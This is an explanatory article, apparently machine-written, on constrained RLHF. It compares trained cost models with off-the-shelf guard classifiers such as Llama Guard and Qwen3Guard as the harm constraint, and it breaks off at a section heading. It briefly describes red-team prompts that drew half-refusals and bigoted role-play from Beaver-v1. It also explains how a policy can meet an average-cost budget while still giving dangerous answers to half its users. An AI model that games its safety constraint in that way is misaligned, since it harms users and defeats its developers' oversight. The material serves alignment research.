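# Trained cost models and off-the-shelf guard classifiers as the safety constraint in RLHF

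## How a harm score becomes a constraint in training

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate harm score, called the cost, under a fixed limit. Researchers can compute the cost with a model they train on human judgements of harm, or with an existing moderation classifier built to filter chatbot traffic. Which works better depends largely on how the training procedure uses the score.

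### Why one score is not enough

Ordinary RLHF has three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, people write example answers, and a pre-trained language model learns to imitate them. Labellers then rank several answers to the same prompt (four to nine for InstructGPT), and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single number as its score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for InstructGPT, adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and it gives a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x.

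The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that optimises against it for long enough will tend to find answers that score well and that nobody wants. For this reason the objective also contains a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Training then maximises

E[R(y, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

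where R is the reward model's score, E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting away from it.

Preferences for a single reward of this kind are hard to label when a request is dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. A labeller should prefer the full answer when judging helpfulness and the refusal when judging harmlessness, so anyone who must record one overall preference has to settle a trade-off that the instructions may not mention.

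In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that models trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other quality would score at chance, so the two qualities conflicted in their data. Preference models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data could still use a single score to reward helpful answers and encourage polite refusals of harmful requests. But the trade-off between help and harm then depends on the composition of the dataset, where a developer cannot easily set it. The InstructGPT team faced the same difficulty. They put helpfulness first in training, asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation,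 and left the harder design decisions to later work.

### The constrained problem

Dai and colleagues, a group at Peking University, moved the trade-off out of the labels and into the optimisation. Their policy receives a reward R for helpfulness and, separately, a cost C for harm, which is meant to be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. What they wanted was a guarantee that C stays at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily deliver this. As Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out, the condition covers every response the policy might possibly give, which makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks. Both groups therefore relax it to a condition on the average:

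maximise E[R(y, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ b

Here b is the budget, the upper limit on the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still states the problem in this form, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves a version of it with the reward and cost models that the Peking group released. The policy in the second paper's experiment is Pythia-70m, which is so small that the experiment tests the optimiser more than the safety of any chatbot people would use.

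A limit on the average cost is much weaker than a limit on the cost of every response. Suppose nine responses each cost −4 and a tenth costs +6. Their average is −3, which meets a budget of −3 even though the tenth response is plainly harmful. Some follow-up methods tighten the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs and not only its mean. The average is still the usual choice, and it is the one that matters for comparing sources of the cost.

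### The multiplier and one step of its update

To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. They write J_R for the average reward and define

J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d

where the offset d is the budget with its sign reversed, so that J_C is positive exactly when the policy is over budget. (The letter is treacherous: other papers in this literature use d for the budget itself.) The problem becomes

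min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R + λ · J_C ]

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost. If J_C is positive, the inner maximisation can push λ up without end, so no policy that stays over budget can be a solution. If J_C is negative, the best λ is zero and only helpfulness counts. In between lies the interesting case, where the policy sits exactly at its budget and λ works as a price: the amount of reward that training will give up for one unit less of cost.

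In practice nobody solves the inner problem outright. Training alternates between a PPO update of the policy and a small update of the multiplier:

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C

where k counts the updates and α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The code keeps a moving average of the cost scores on the policy's responses and uses it to estimate J_C.

In the second of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues started λ at 0.5, set α to 0.04 and chose a budget of −3, which makes d equal to 3. If the average cost is −1, it is on the harmless side of zero but still over budget, since J_C = −1 + 3 = 2. The update adds 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04 to ln λ, which raises λ from 0.5 to about 0.52. If the average cost were −5 instead, J_C would be −2 and λ would fall to about 0.48.

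λ appears on the right-hand side of its own update, so the four per cent rise gets larger as λ grows. If the average cost stayed at −1, the multiplier would double to 1 in about thirteen updates, and the next doubling would take roughly half as many. A persistent excess therefore makes training strongly favour safety over everything else. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier, which prevents this runaway growth.

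The multiplier sets the relative weights of the two scores in the policy loss. Dai and colleagues divide the loss by 1 + λ, so the reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). In the example, the cost's share rises from 33.3% to 34.2%. They also attach half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the pull towards the reference model has the same strength for any value of λ.

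Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive weight λ with a fixed weight ν, using the combined score R − ν · C, at seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive method. This evidence is old and narrow, since GPT-4 judged the comparisons and all of them were against one starting model, Alpaca-7B. In theory, when the Lagrangian method works as it should, the policy it finds is also optimal for a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ. The adaptive method therefore probably helps mainly by finding a good weight during training, without a separate run for every candidate, rather than by reaching policies that no fixed weight could reach.

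Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the multiplier for a different reason. In theory, such updates guarantee only that the policy meets the constraint on average across training iterations, and averaging a large model's weights over its training history is impractical. They instead use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the budget, and they prove that a large enough penalty weight can make the excess arbitrarily small, at least for the optimal policy. Their constraint still applies to the expected cost, not to each response. Replacing the multiplier therefore removes one source of instability, but training still uses the scorer in the same way, by comparing its average score with a budget.

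### Two places to get the cost

A cost model, in the strict sense, is a network trained on harm labels to supply C. The best-known examples come from the Peking group, which built them on the kind of data that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes. Annotators first decide whether a question and answer together are safe or unsafe, checking fourteen categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine can rank near the top for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues fit the cost model to both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Its output is a single unbounded number, with zero as the intended border between safe and unsafe, so a budget of −3 on this scale can't be read as a percentage.

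A guard model is a general moderation classifier that labels text safe or unsafe, usually alongside a deployed chatbot. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides this task into prompt moderation, which classifies the user's request, and response moderation, which classifies the chatbot's answer in the context of the request. Only response moderation can supply a cost, because the policy does not choose its prompts.

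Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built *Llama Guard*, an early open guard classifier. Meta's red team labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses, and the developers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them, keeping the rest for evaluation. Its input is a written list of harm categories and the conversation, so a user can swap in a different list. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" gives a score between 0 and 1, which could serve as the cost. If the probabilities are reliable, their average estimates the share of responses that are unsafe, and a developer could cap it at, say, 0.05.

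Other guard models differ in ways that affect how a verdict is turned into a number. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard also detects whether a response is a refusal. Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context or policy, and anyone using the model as a cost has to assign a number to that verdict. The Qwen team trained a policy with Qwen3Guard's verdicts, but they put the verdicts in the reward, with no budget or multiplier. Most published work with guard models does the same, so its results are only indirect evidence about constrained training.

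### Ranking and average level

The training loop uses the cost in two ways, which have different requirements. The PPO update to the policy depends on the differences in cost between responses. If a scorer added 3 to every cost, those differences would stay the same, and so would the direction in which a given λ pushes the policy. For this use, the cost has to rank responses well, especially those the current policy produces.

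The multiplier update depends on the harm scores only through their average. If every score rises by 3, an average of −4, which meets a budget of −3, becomes −1, which exceeds it, and λ starts to increase although no response has changed. A scorer can also have the correct average but fail to guide the policy. If 5% of responses are unsafe and the scorer assigns 0.05 to every response, its average is exactly right, but the policy gets no signal about what to change.

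Training only on comparisons determines how a model ranks responses but not the absolute level of its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes this for reward models: the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of shift matters more for a cost than for a reward, because the average cost is compared with a limit. Setting the level of a cost also takes more than a single shift, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons allow a different shift for every prompt.

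Dai and colleagues recognised both roles, explaining that the human rankings give the direction of optimisation and the safety labels make it possible to balance harm against helpfulness during training. A guard model is trained to give absolute verdicts, so its score has an obvious zero, but it was not trained to rank unsafe responses by severity. Even if it filters well, its average score may be inaccurate on responses from a policy that is changing during training.

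The case for training a cost model is that the harm score must both steer the policy and meet a numerical budget, so it should be learned from human harm labels collected for that purpose, on responses like the policy's own. Those who favour a guard model can argue that existing classifiers already judge whether a response is unsafe under broad written safety policies, so a developer can turn their verdicts into a cost without collecting more labels and spend the effort saved on checking that cost.

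## The case for training a cost model on human harm labels

If a single overall preference makes annotators settle the trade-off between help and harm themselves, they should agree less often than when they judge the two separately. Dai and colleagues, the Peking group, checked this on responses from their first round of training. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements they inspected, but less than 80% of the single preferences. The gaps in agreement between crowdworkers are not large, and about a third of the separate safety judgements still conflicted, but people do seem to be more consistent about harm when they aren't asked to trade it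 against usefulness.

Once harm has its own labels, a model can learn it separately. Dai and colleagues treat harmfulness as something people perceive in a response, so they want the cost to come from human judgements of actual responses. Because training changes what the policy writes, labels on old responses may be a poor guide to new ones. Dai and colleagues therefore label fresh responses and train a new cost model in every round.

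### The loss, term by term

Each training example for the cost model contains a prompt x, two responses to it, a harmlessness ranking of the two, and a safety label for each. In the group's notation y_w is the response that "wins" the comparison, which here (confusingly) means the more harmful one, and y_l is the other. The label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Training minimises

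L = −E[log σ(C(y_w, x) − C(y_l, x))]
 − E[log σ(s_w · C(y_w, x)) + log σ(s_l · C(y_l, x))]
 + μ · E[C(y, x)²]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The top line is the ranking term, which is the ordinary reward model loss with harm in place of quality. It is small when the more harmful response has a much higher cost, and it grows when the order is wrong. The middle line has one term for each safety label, which is small when an unsafe response has a cost well above zero or a safe response has a cost well below it. The last line is a regularisation term that penalises large scores of either sign, and the developer chooses its strength, μ.

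Dai and colleagues give an elegant reason for adding the label terms to a model of comparisons. Imagine a response y₀ to the same prompt that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and let its cost be zero. To label a real response unsafe is then to say that it is more harmful than y₀, and the comparison model gives that judgement the probability

σ(C(y, x) − C(y₀, x)) = σ(C(y, x))

A response with a cost of +2 therefore has an 88% chance of ranking as more harmful than the borderline response y₀, and a response with a cost of −1 has a 27% chance. Nobody needs to write y₀ or know what it would look like. Each safety label acts as one more comparison, between the labelled response and y₀. Rankings alone would allow a different constant to be added to the costs for each prompt. The safety labels remove this freedom because each prompt has its own borderline response, and all of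 these have a cost of zero.

Suppose the unsafe response in a pair costs +2 and the safe one −1. Leaving regularisation aside, the loss is

- ranking term: −log σ(2 − (−1)) = −log σ(3) ≈ 0.049
- label term for the unsafe response: −log σ(2) ≈ 0.127
- label term for the safe response: −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313

which makes about 0.49 in total. Now add 3 to both costs, so that they become +5 and +2. The difference is still 3 and the ranking term is still 0.049. The unsafe response does slightly better than before, at 0.007. But the safe response is now on the wrong side of zero, and its term jumps to 2.127. The total is about 2.18. As far as the rankings are concerned the two scorers are equally good, and only the labels make the shifted one worse. It is the labels, then, that fix the zero point from which the budget is measured.

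Dai and colleagues also trained a version of the cost model without the safety-label terms on their first-round data. It predicted 69.5% of the harmlessness rankings in the test set but only 55.4% of the safety labels, and its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The full cost model predicted 74.47% of the rankings and 95.62% of the labels. The five-point gain on the rankings may come from the annotation rules, under which a safe response always ranks as less harmful than an unsafe one. When the group instead dropped the rankings and used a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

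The rankings matter for pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe, which made up about 85% of the first round. In these pairs, the label terms push the two scores in the same direction, so only the ranking term can separate them. A policy that still answers most dangerous questions badly may only be able to improve from very harmful answers to somewhat harmful ones, and a cost model trained on rankings can detect that improvement.

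The regularisation term keeps the scores from growing too large. Once a response is on the correct side of zero, its label term keeps shrinking as the score moves further out, so the first two lines of the loss put no limit on the score's size. Costs of +10 and −10 would bring those lines almost to zero. But with μ = 0.01 and an average over the two responses, the penalty on that pair is 1.0, against 0.025 for the pair at +2 and −1, so the scores closer to zero have the lower total loss. Dai and colleagues set μ to zero in their first round and to 0.01 afterwards.

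Zero has a clear meaning in this design, but a score's distance from zero has a much looser one because the ranking term also stretches the scores. In the usage example on the model card for version 1.0 of PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, a polite reply to "hello" gets a cost of −10.75. If taken literally, the formula for y₀ would give that reply a chance of about one in 47,000 of being more harmful than a borderline reply.

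### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The group started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with instruction training and hardly any safety training. They chose it partly because it could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which made comparisons easier to collect. They called the policies from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Each round started with a mix of prompts unrelated to safety, dangerous prompts that the current policy already handled well, and dangerous prompts that it still got wrong. From round two onwards, researchers also attacked the latest policy by hand (red-teaming) and added prompts that had worked. The current policy then wrote three to six responses to each prompt at several levels of randomness. Crowdworkers labelled and ranked the responses, and the researchers used the results to train a new reward model and a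 new cost model, each with seven billion parameters, the same size as the policy. They then ran constrained training with a KL penalty for drift from the previous round's policy, so the policy could move further from Alpaca-7B over three rounds than a single run would have allowed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-team prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
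| Response pairs with labels | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with both responses unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Budget for the average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost model: ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: safety classification accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

After the first round, Dai and colleagues tightened the budget. They also raised the multiplier's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04, so λ reacted more strongly to any given excess.

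The table also contains the best evidence for retraining. Both responses were unsafe in 44% of the pairs in the first round, but in only 6% by the third. In round three, a cost model trained only on Alpaca-7B's responses would have been scoring a kind of text that was much rarer in its training data. The kinds of failure changed too. When a red-teamer asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer, compared knives and guns, and then declined again. Dai and colleagues regard such half-refusals as an intermediate stage of training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Other successful attacks asked the policy to play a bigot, to list the advantages of something harmful, or to write a program that judges government officials by race. A scorer that had learned to treat the opening words of a refusal as a sign of safety would miss the half-refusals, and fresh labels could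 teach it to catch them.

The experiment did not include a run that kept the first cost model for all three rounds. It introduced new prompts, new labels, a new cost model and a tighter budget together, so it doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from retraining the cost model.

The cost model classified 95.62% of responses correctly in round one and about 85% in later rounds. Harder prompts are one likely cause of the drop, since the red-team prompts were included because they had drawn unsafe responses from the policy. The changing mix of labels makes even the later figures hard to interpret. About 49% of responses in the labelled pairs were safe in round one, 70% in round two and 89% in round three. If the test data had the same mix, a scorer that called every response safe would have been useless as a constraint but 89% accurate in round three, compared with 85.88% for the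 cost model. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a cost model once most of the policy's responses are safe. It is more important to measure how many of the few remaining unsafe responses the model catches and how many safe ones it flags by mistake.

The group also trained another pair of models on evenly balanced data from all three rounds, to score every policy on one scale. The cost model in this pair classified 85.83% of responses correctly and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. Because the data was balanced, the 85.83% is a better result than the similar figure for round three. The group could not have used this cost model to train the policies, because most of its data did not exist until the earlier policies had been trained and attacked.

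### How much safer and more helpful the policy became

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the policies' responses in pairs, and the group converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to score players by their wins and losses. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, the human ratings rose by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness, while GPT-4's ratings rose by 244.91 and 268.31. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons, and 364 points means about 89%.

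Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, which matters because a policy can lower its cost simply by refusing everything. The constraint also worked as it should in theory. According to Dai and colleagues, the policy was safe enough by round three that training mainly maintained harmlessness and optimized for helpfulness.

These results are from 2023 and start from a model that gave harmful answers more than half the time on this test, which left a lot of room to improve. The evaluators were also not strictly independent. The crowdworkers who flagged harmful responses came from the group's own annotation team, so the 2.45% mainly shows that the policy had learned to meet the standard it was trained on. GPT-4 took no part in the training signal, but its instructions for judging harmlessness listed the same fourteen harm categories. They also asked for more helpful information from responses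 that were already safe, so its harmlessness score partly depended on helpfulness. Because the evaluation prompts came largely from safety tests and red-teaming, the gain in helpfulness is weak evidence about ordinary requests, where over-refusal would do the most damage.

In the earlier BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues used the same method to train Alpaca-7B against a reward model and a cost model built from about 30,000 labelled responses. GPT-4 preferred the new policy to Alpaca-7B in 85.57% of comparisons for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness. The two papers very probably describe the same first round, so this is probably not a second success for the design. The reward model's accuracy (78.13%) and the cost model's accuracy on safety labels (95.62%) are identical to those of Beaver-v1, and the ranking accuracies differ by only a tenth of a point.

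The BeaverTails paper also compares the constrained run with ordinary PPO trained on the same annotators' rankings of responses by a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. The PPO policy beat Alpaca-7B in 65.07% of comparisons for helpfulness and 68.64% for harmlessness, far behind the constrained run on both. PPO on Anthropic's older preference data did about as well (64.93% and 66.21%), and those policies often declined to answer or gave very little detail. Ji and colleagues attribute the constrained run's advantage to labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. That may be right, but the constrained run also used a different optimiser, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

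### Seven fixed weights, and what they test

The adaptive multiplier outperformed seven fixed weights. This comparison comes closer to isolating one component, because it keeps the cost model and replaces only the multiplier. With a fixed weight, the cost model's zero point has no effect on training, since PPO learns only from differences between scores.

The fixed-weight runs could therefore have used a cost model with an arbitrary zero, as long as it spaced the responses in the same way. Only the adaptive method needs a zero that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because it compares the average cost with a budget. So the seven runs indirectly test whether the safety labels give training anything beyond a better ranking, and GPT-4's judgments indicated that they do.

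The test is still coarse. The weights jump from 2 to 5, and 5 already favoured harmlessness too much, so a better compromise may lie between them. A run with the weight fixed at the adaptive method's final λ would have been more informative than a run at 100. The adaptive method's practical advantage, that it needs no search for a weight, is easier to defend, especially since a developer would probably have to repeat the search whenever the reward model or the prompts changed.

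In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B with different starting multipliers, either holding the multiplier fixed or letting it adapt. The fixed runs were very sensitive to the value chosen, and those with extreme values produced gibberish. The adaptive runs reached win rates of about 70% for both helpfulness and safety regardless of the starting value. This supports the same conclusion on a newer model and another kind of input, but the research groups overlap and the judge was again a language model, GPT-4o.

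### Admitted limits

Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. It covers only single-turn dialogue, with one question and one answer, so neither the labels nor the cost model covers a user who approaches something harmful over several innocuous messages. They used LLaMA and Alpaca as base models and noted that Llama 2 had already overtaken both. They wanted to mix LLaMA's original pre-training data into the training to preserve the policy's general abilities, but they had no access to it and used Alpaca's instruction data instead. They also lacked a large, high-quality set of example answers for supervised training.

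Safe RLHF describes the financial cost of its human labels as substantial. Its three rounds needed more than 95,000 labelled pairs, each with a helpfulness ranking, a harmlessness ranking and two safety labels, from about seventy trained crowdworkers. A developer who accepts the argument for retraining has to pay for another batch of labels with each new policy. Useful labels also become scarcer as the policy gets safer. In round three, 83% of the pairs contained two safe responses, which people still had to read and rank. Researchers therefore searched for failures, which is slower than sampling prompts from a public dataset and requires more skilled people.

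In addition to training, the group recommended checking prompts before generation and responses after it. So even the strongest advocates of a trained cost model did not expect it to replace a separate filter.

### Later work with the same design

The Peking group's *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) keeps the separate reward and cost models, and compares training on separate preferences with training on a single preference for three Alpaca models. The separate preferences gave clearly better results for helpfulness and harmlessness. But as in the BeaverTails experiment, the single-preference runs used ordinary RLHF and the others used Safe RLHF, so the comparison changes both the labels and the training method.

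*Safe RLHF-V* changes more. Its cost model keeps the same ranking and label terms but multiplies the label terms by a weight k, so a developer can choose how much the position of zero matters relative to the order of the responses. The original loss effectively sets k to 1. The multiplier λ also has an upper limit, because Ji and colleagues found that the plain update could make an image model collapse. In the training run they describe, the starting policy exceeded the cost threshold, and λ quickly rose to its limit. It stayed there while unsafe responses became less common, oscillated when the average cost was near the threshold, and finally fell to zero.

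*Safe RLHF-V* also gives the most useful figures on how much data a cost model needs. With 5,000 preference pairs, the image reward model already predicted 82.2% of rankings, but the cost model predicted only 54.5%, barely better than chance. A developer who stopped there because the reward model looked good would have had an almost useless cost model. The cost model reached 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000. Its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe rose from 66.1% with 5,000 pairs to 87.8% with 10,000 and 89.7% with 30,000. Since most of the improvement came by 10,000 pairs, a developer might get by with perhaps a third of the 30,000 or so pairs that the text experiments used in every round.

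The policies trained with these models improved on both safety and helpfulness. On the group's own evaluation set, GPT-4o preferred the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B to the original in 57.9% of comparisons for safety and 77.0% for helpfulness. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 68.9% and 72.0%. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with PPO on the safety preferences alone won 95.7% of the safety comparisons, so the constrained version traded a good deal of safety for helpfulness, as intended when a constraint has some slack.

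The labels in *Safe RLHF-V* are not purely human. Ji and colleagues support their annotation of responses by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators in accuracy and consistency. If GPT-4o helped produce the labels, its evaluation of the finished policies is not independent. Using a model as an annotator also weakens the original reason for training a cost model, which was that people should decide what counts as harm.

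## The case for using an existing classifier as the cost

A developer who uses an off-the-shelf guard model can skip most of the labelling that made Safe RLHF expensive. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of over 1.19 million samples, many of them labelled by other Qwen models, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the resulting model. Reuse also saves computation. Du and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for needing a lot of memory and computation to train three models: the reward model, the cost model and the policy. Using a guard model as the cost means the developer doesn't have to train the cost model.

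### What a guard model offers

Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier's size matters more in training than in most other uses, because it has to score every response the policy writes. The smallest version is less than a tenth the size of the Peking group's cost models, and it scores only about two points lower than the largest version on English responses.

| Guard model | Parameters | English responses (F1) | Responses in 17 languages (F1) |
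|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67.5 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 79.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 83.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.9 | 77.6 |

F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the guard flags. A perfect score is 100. These averages come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so the Qwen team was testing its own product. The team also used the better of two Qwen3Guard settings for each test, but using the stricter setting throughout lowers the largest model's English average only from 83.9 to 83.6.

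Qwen3Guard's advertised support for 119 languages warrants more caution. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and the tests on responses cover 17 languages. In most of the others, the guard depends on the underlying Qwen3 model's existing abilities. It may well work there, but a developer who trains a policy in one of those languages should test the guard first. Testing is still much cheaper than recruiting and training annotators for each language.

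A guard model also comes with a written policy, which anyone can read before deciding what a budget should limit. Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories for responses, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright, and its output includes the category when it flags something. A developer could give each category its own budget and multiplier, with a much stricter limit on self-harm than on copyright violations. The cost model from Safe RLHF gives one number for all harms, so it can't support separate limits.

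Some guards also label refusals. Qwen3Guard labels every response it classifies as a refusal or not, and its 4-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 94.6 and 90.2 on two tests of refusal detection, slightly ahead of WildGuard's 93.3 and 88.6. A developer could use this label to add a second constraint that limits how often the policy refuses legitimate requests.

Guard developers also keep releasing new models. Meta's Llama Guard line had reached version 4 by the time of the Qwen3Guard comparison. Newer guards can cover kinds of text that hardly existed when the Peking group collected its labels. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 84.0 and WildGuard 71.4 on a test of reasoning traces, the long working-out that many current models write before they answer. *ExpGuard*, from 2026, covers finance, medicine and law, where general guards miss harm that depends on technical vocabulary. One example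 is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to account for risk. ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 15.3% at classifying responses on a test set annotated by domain experts, though the same team built the test and the guard.

But a newer guard isn't always better. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both averages in the table, and by more than twelve points across the 17 languages. Swapping guards between training runs also changes what the budget means, because two guards can give the same responses different average scores.

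### Turning a verdict into a cost

Guard models give their verdicts as words, but constrained training requires a number. Suppose a user asks how to break into a house, and the policy declines but then lists the tools a burglar would carry. For its verdict, the guard assigns a probability of 0.72 to "unsafe" and 0.18 to "safe", and the remaining 0.10 goes to words that would make no sense there. There are three obvious ways to score the response.

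- As a label, the cost is 1, because "unsafe" is the likelier verdict.
- As a probability, it is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80, after leaving out the irrelevant words.
- As log-odds, it is ln(0.72 / 0.18) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The differences between these scores show up when the guard scores other responses to the same request. The figures here are invented but realistic.

| Response | Label | Probability | Log-odds |
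|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| Refusal that lists the tools | 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Full instructions and advice on evading the police | 1 | 0.998 | 6.21 |

The label is the easiest to budget. Its average is the share of responses that the guard flags, so a budget of 0.05 means that the guard may flag one response in twenty. But the three bad responses now get the same cost, so the policy gains nothing by moving from the worst to the mildest. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how often all the responses to a prompt get the same label. It trains a policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses get the same score. Of 598 candidate harmful prompts, Han kept the 130 on which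 a judge labelled some of the starting model's four responses harmful and others not. For the other 78%, a 0/1 cost would have given the policy no direction.

The probability keeps the order of the four responses, and if it is reliable, its average still estimates the share of responses that are unsafe. But it changes little near the extremes. Going from the worst response to ordinary full instructions lowers the cost by only 0.018, while going from the half-refusal to a plain refusal lowers it by 0.79. A policy that still gives dangerous answers to most dangerous requests therefore gets its weakest signal on the responses it most needs to change.

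Log-odds spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1 again. They also most closely match the output of a trained cost model, because the label terms in Dai and colleagues' loss are the ordinary training loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the cost C as its log-odds. A guard's log-odds are therefore roughly what the cost model would have produced if it had been trained without its ranking term and on someone else's labels. They measure the guard's confidence that a response is unsafe, which may differ from how harmful the response is.

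However, a policy can keep its average log-odds within budget while still doing a great deal of harm. If it gave full instructions to half of its users and a plain refusal to the other half, the average would be (3.89 − 4.60) / 2 ≈ −0.35, which meets a budget of zero. The average probability would be about 0.50, far above any sensible limit. Trained cost models have the same problem because their scores are also unbounded. A developer could use log-odds in the policy update and probabilities in the multiplier update, but the multiplier would then be adjusted using one quantity and used to weight another, and the usual theory of the Lagrangian would no longer strictly apply. Han avoids this mismatch by using the same probability for the penalty and the constraint.

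Using Qwen3Guard also requires choosing how to count its third verdict, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Suppose the guard labels two out of 100 responses unsafe and six controversial. The average label is 0.08 in strict mode and 0.02 in loose mode. With a budget of 0.05, the same responses would therefore raise the multiplier in strict mode and lower it in loose mode. Counting each controversial response as 0.5 gives an average of 0.05, exactly on the budget. However, the Qwen team used the label for text on which a stricter and a more lenient classifier disagreed, so it marks disputed cases rather than the moderate harm that a value of 0.5 suggests.

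The choice between strict and loose mode affects a guard's scores. On the test set from Safe RLHF, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. On a test of whether guards wrongly flag harmless replies to alarming questions, loose mode scores slightly higher, 93.7 against 92.1.

Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which may suit training well, although it was built to stop a chatbot mid-answer. It classifies a response token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. It outputs a probability for each of the three verdicts directly, so a developer doesn't need to extract them from the wording of an answer. In nearly 86% of the responses tested, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the harm. A cost of this kind could in principle indicate where the policy's answer went wrong, which a single score at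 the end can't do. The streaming version's average accuracy is about two points lower than that of the version that reads whole responses.

### Guard verdicts in the reward

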